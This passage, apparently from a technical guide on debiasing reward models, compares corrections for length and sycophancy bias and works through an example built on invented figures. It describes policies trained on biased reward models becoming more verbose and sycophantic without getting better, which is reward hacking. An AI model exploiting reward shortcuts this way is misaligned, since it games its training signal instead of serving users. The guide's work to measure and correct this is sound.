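| Length penalty on a finished model | No | Length only | To set the strength | None | 6.0 points on Easy |
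| Projection | No | Yes | To set the strength | None | 0.8 points on RewardBench 2 |
| SteerRM | No | Yes | No | None, given a public autoencoder | 5.1 points on Easy |
| BiasReducer | No | A list of candidates | Yes, from the source data | A small autoencoder | Not measured on Easy |

Source tags take almost no effort to keep if the developer records them from the start, but they can be hard to recover after the data is merged. Trusted pairs are more expensive, but a developer with the budget for only one item should buy them, because they make it possible to compare all the others.

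Applying several corrections together doesn't always reduce accuracy more than applying one. Fein and colleagues found that removing the directions for length, answer position and uncertainty together lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy by 0.8 points, the same drop as removing the length direction alone.

### Whether a less biased reward model gives a better policy

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies, one with the original RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and one with the version corrected by BiasReducer. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers, scoring quality from 1 to 10. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

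| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The original reward model made the Qwen policy much more verbose and hardly any better, while the corrected one improved quality by 0.29 points. For Llama, both reward models improved quality by about the same amount, but only the corrected one reduced verbosity and sycophancy. The experiment compares the corrected reward models only with the original versions, so it doesn't show whether RRM would have produced an equally good policy.

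Other corrections have also shortened answers without an obvious loss of quality. The clearest case is Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero regularisation, which has no length term, so removing a specific shortcut such as length isn't the only way to get this result.

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons between policies trained with different regularisers. The policy trained with their consistency method won 50.6% of comparisons and the GRM policy won 47.3%. With about 500 prompts, a difference this small could be due to chance. The judge was also a reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, which scored 87.8% on Easy and 47.5% on Hard when Sun and colleagues tested it. That gap reflects a style bias, which may have favoured the GRM policy's longer answers.

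A better RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the neuron-editing experiments, the regression correction scored about 20 points higher on RM-Bench Hard than the simple length penalty, but the policy trained with it had a slightly lower length-controlled win rate.

Corrections can also fail if they look at all prompts together, because a policy's answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, length and reward have a correlation of zero over the four answers:

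| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 2.0 |
| A | 200 words | 3.0 |
| B | 300 words | 1.5 |
| B | 400 words | 2.5 |

The longer answer still wins by one point on each prompt, so best-of-2 sampling would choose it every time. Fein and colleagues compared their projection with a length calibration fitted across prompts, using each method to choose the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The projection did better on both the within-prompt correlation and the length-controlled win rate. A developer should therefore measure length bias separately for each prompt and then average the results.

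### A worked choice for three sources

Suppose a developer has 90,000 pairs from three sources and wants to train a general assistant. The audit counts how often the longer answer won. Careful judges then relabel 400 random pairs from each source, without seeing the original labels. These figures are invented.

| Source | Pairs | Labels from | Longer answer wins | Careful judges prefer the longer answer |
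|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 60,000 | A language model | 66% | 56% |
| Chat votes | 25,000 | Users | 60% | 58% |
| Safety | 5,000 | Trained annotators | 38% | 37% |

With 400 pairs, the judges' figures are accurate to about five points. The general instructions therefore have a clear length bias of about 10 points. The chat votes have no detectable bias. In the safety data, short answers usually win because many of them are justified refusals, so that preference should stay.

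Weighting the sources differently is a poor first choice here. The biased source contains two thirds of the pairs, and most of its labels are still useful. Giving more weight to the safety data would balance the length counts, but it could teach the reward model to prefer short refusals elsewhere.

The developer should first train an ordinary reward model, then try a length penalty and a projection on the finished model. The bias is already identified, and both corrections are easy to undo and require no retraining. A full test of patterning or a large relabelling project would be hard to justify before the developer has tried these corrections.

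To set the strength, the developer needs trusted pairs from outside the three sources. A reasonable set has 400 pairs in which the better answer is longer, 400 in which the answers are about equally long and 400 in which the better answer is shorter. Half of each group is for choosing the correction and half for the final test. The developer also needs some harmless prompts that sound dangerous, since patterning did most damage there. The results on the first half might be:

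| Correction | Better answer is longer | Equal length | Better answer is shorter | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 74% | 46% | 91% |
| Half strength | 85% | 74% | 57% | 90% |
| Full strength | 77% | 73% | 66% | 79% |

Across the pool, careful judges prefer the longer answer in about 56% of pairs. On pairs that differ in length, half strength therefore improves accuracy by 0.56 × (−3) + 0.44 × 11 = 3.2 points, while full strength improves it by 2.6. Half strength also preserves accuracy on the harmless prompts, so it is the better choice even though its Hard-style score is lower.

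Next, the developer should check the correction on the unused half of the trusted pairs. After that, the original and corrected reward models should each pick the best of 16 answers to each of several hundred new prompts, and people should compare the two picks without knowing which model chose which. This comparison tests the correction under mild optimisation and costs much less than training a policy.

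The results determine what to do next:

- If accuracy on equal-length pairs falls by more than about five points at every useful strength, the correction is removing information about quality. The developer should switch to counterfactual pairs for the general instructions, with the same model rewriting both answers.
- If the length bias shrinks but the reward model still favours the model that wrote most of the winning general answers, a length correction can't fix the problem. Relabelling part of that source is the better next step.
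- If accuracy is poor in all three length groups, bias is not the main problem. A stronger base model or better labels should come first, and GRM is worth trying if the usable data is small.
- If people prefer the original reward model's choices, the correction is too strong or the extra length was useful. The developer should reduce the strength, and drop the correction if that doesn't help.
- If people like the corrected choices at least as much, and the answers are no longer than before, the developer can stop correcting and train the policy, repeating the human comparison at several points during training.
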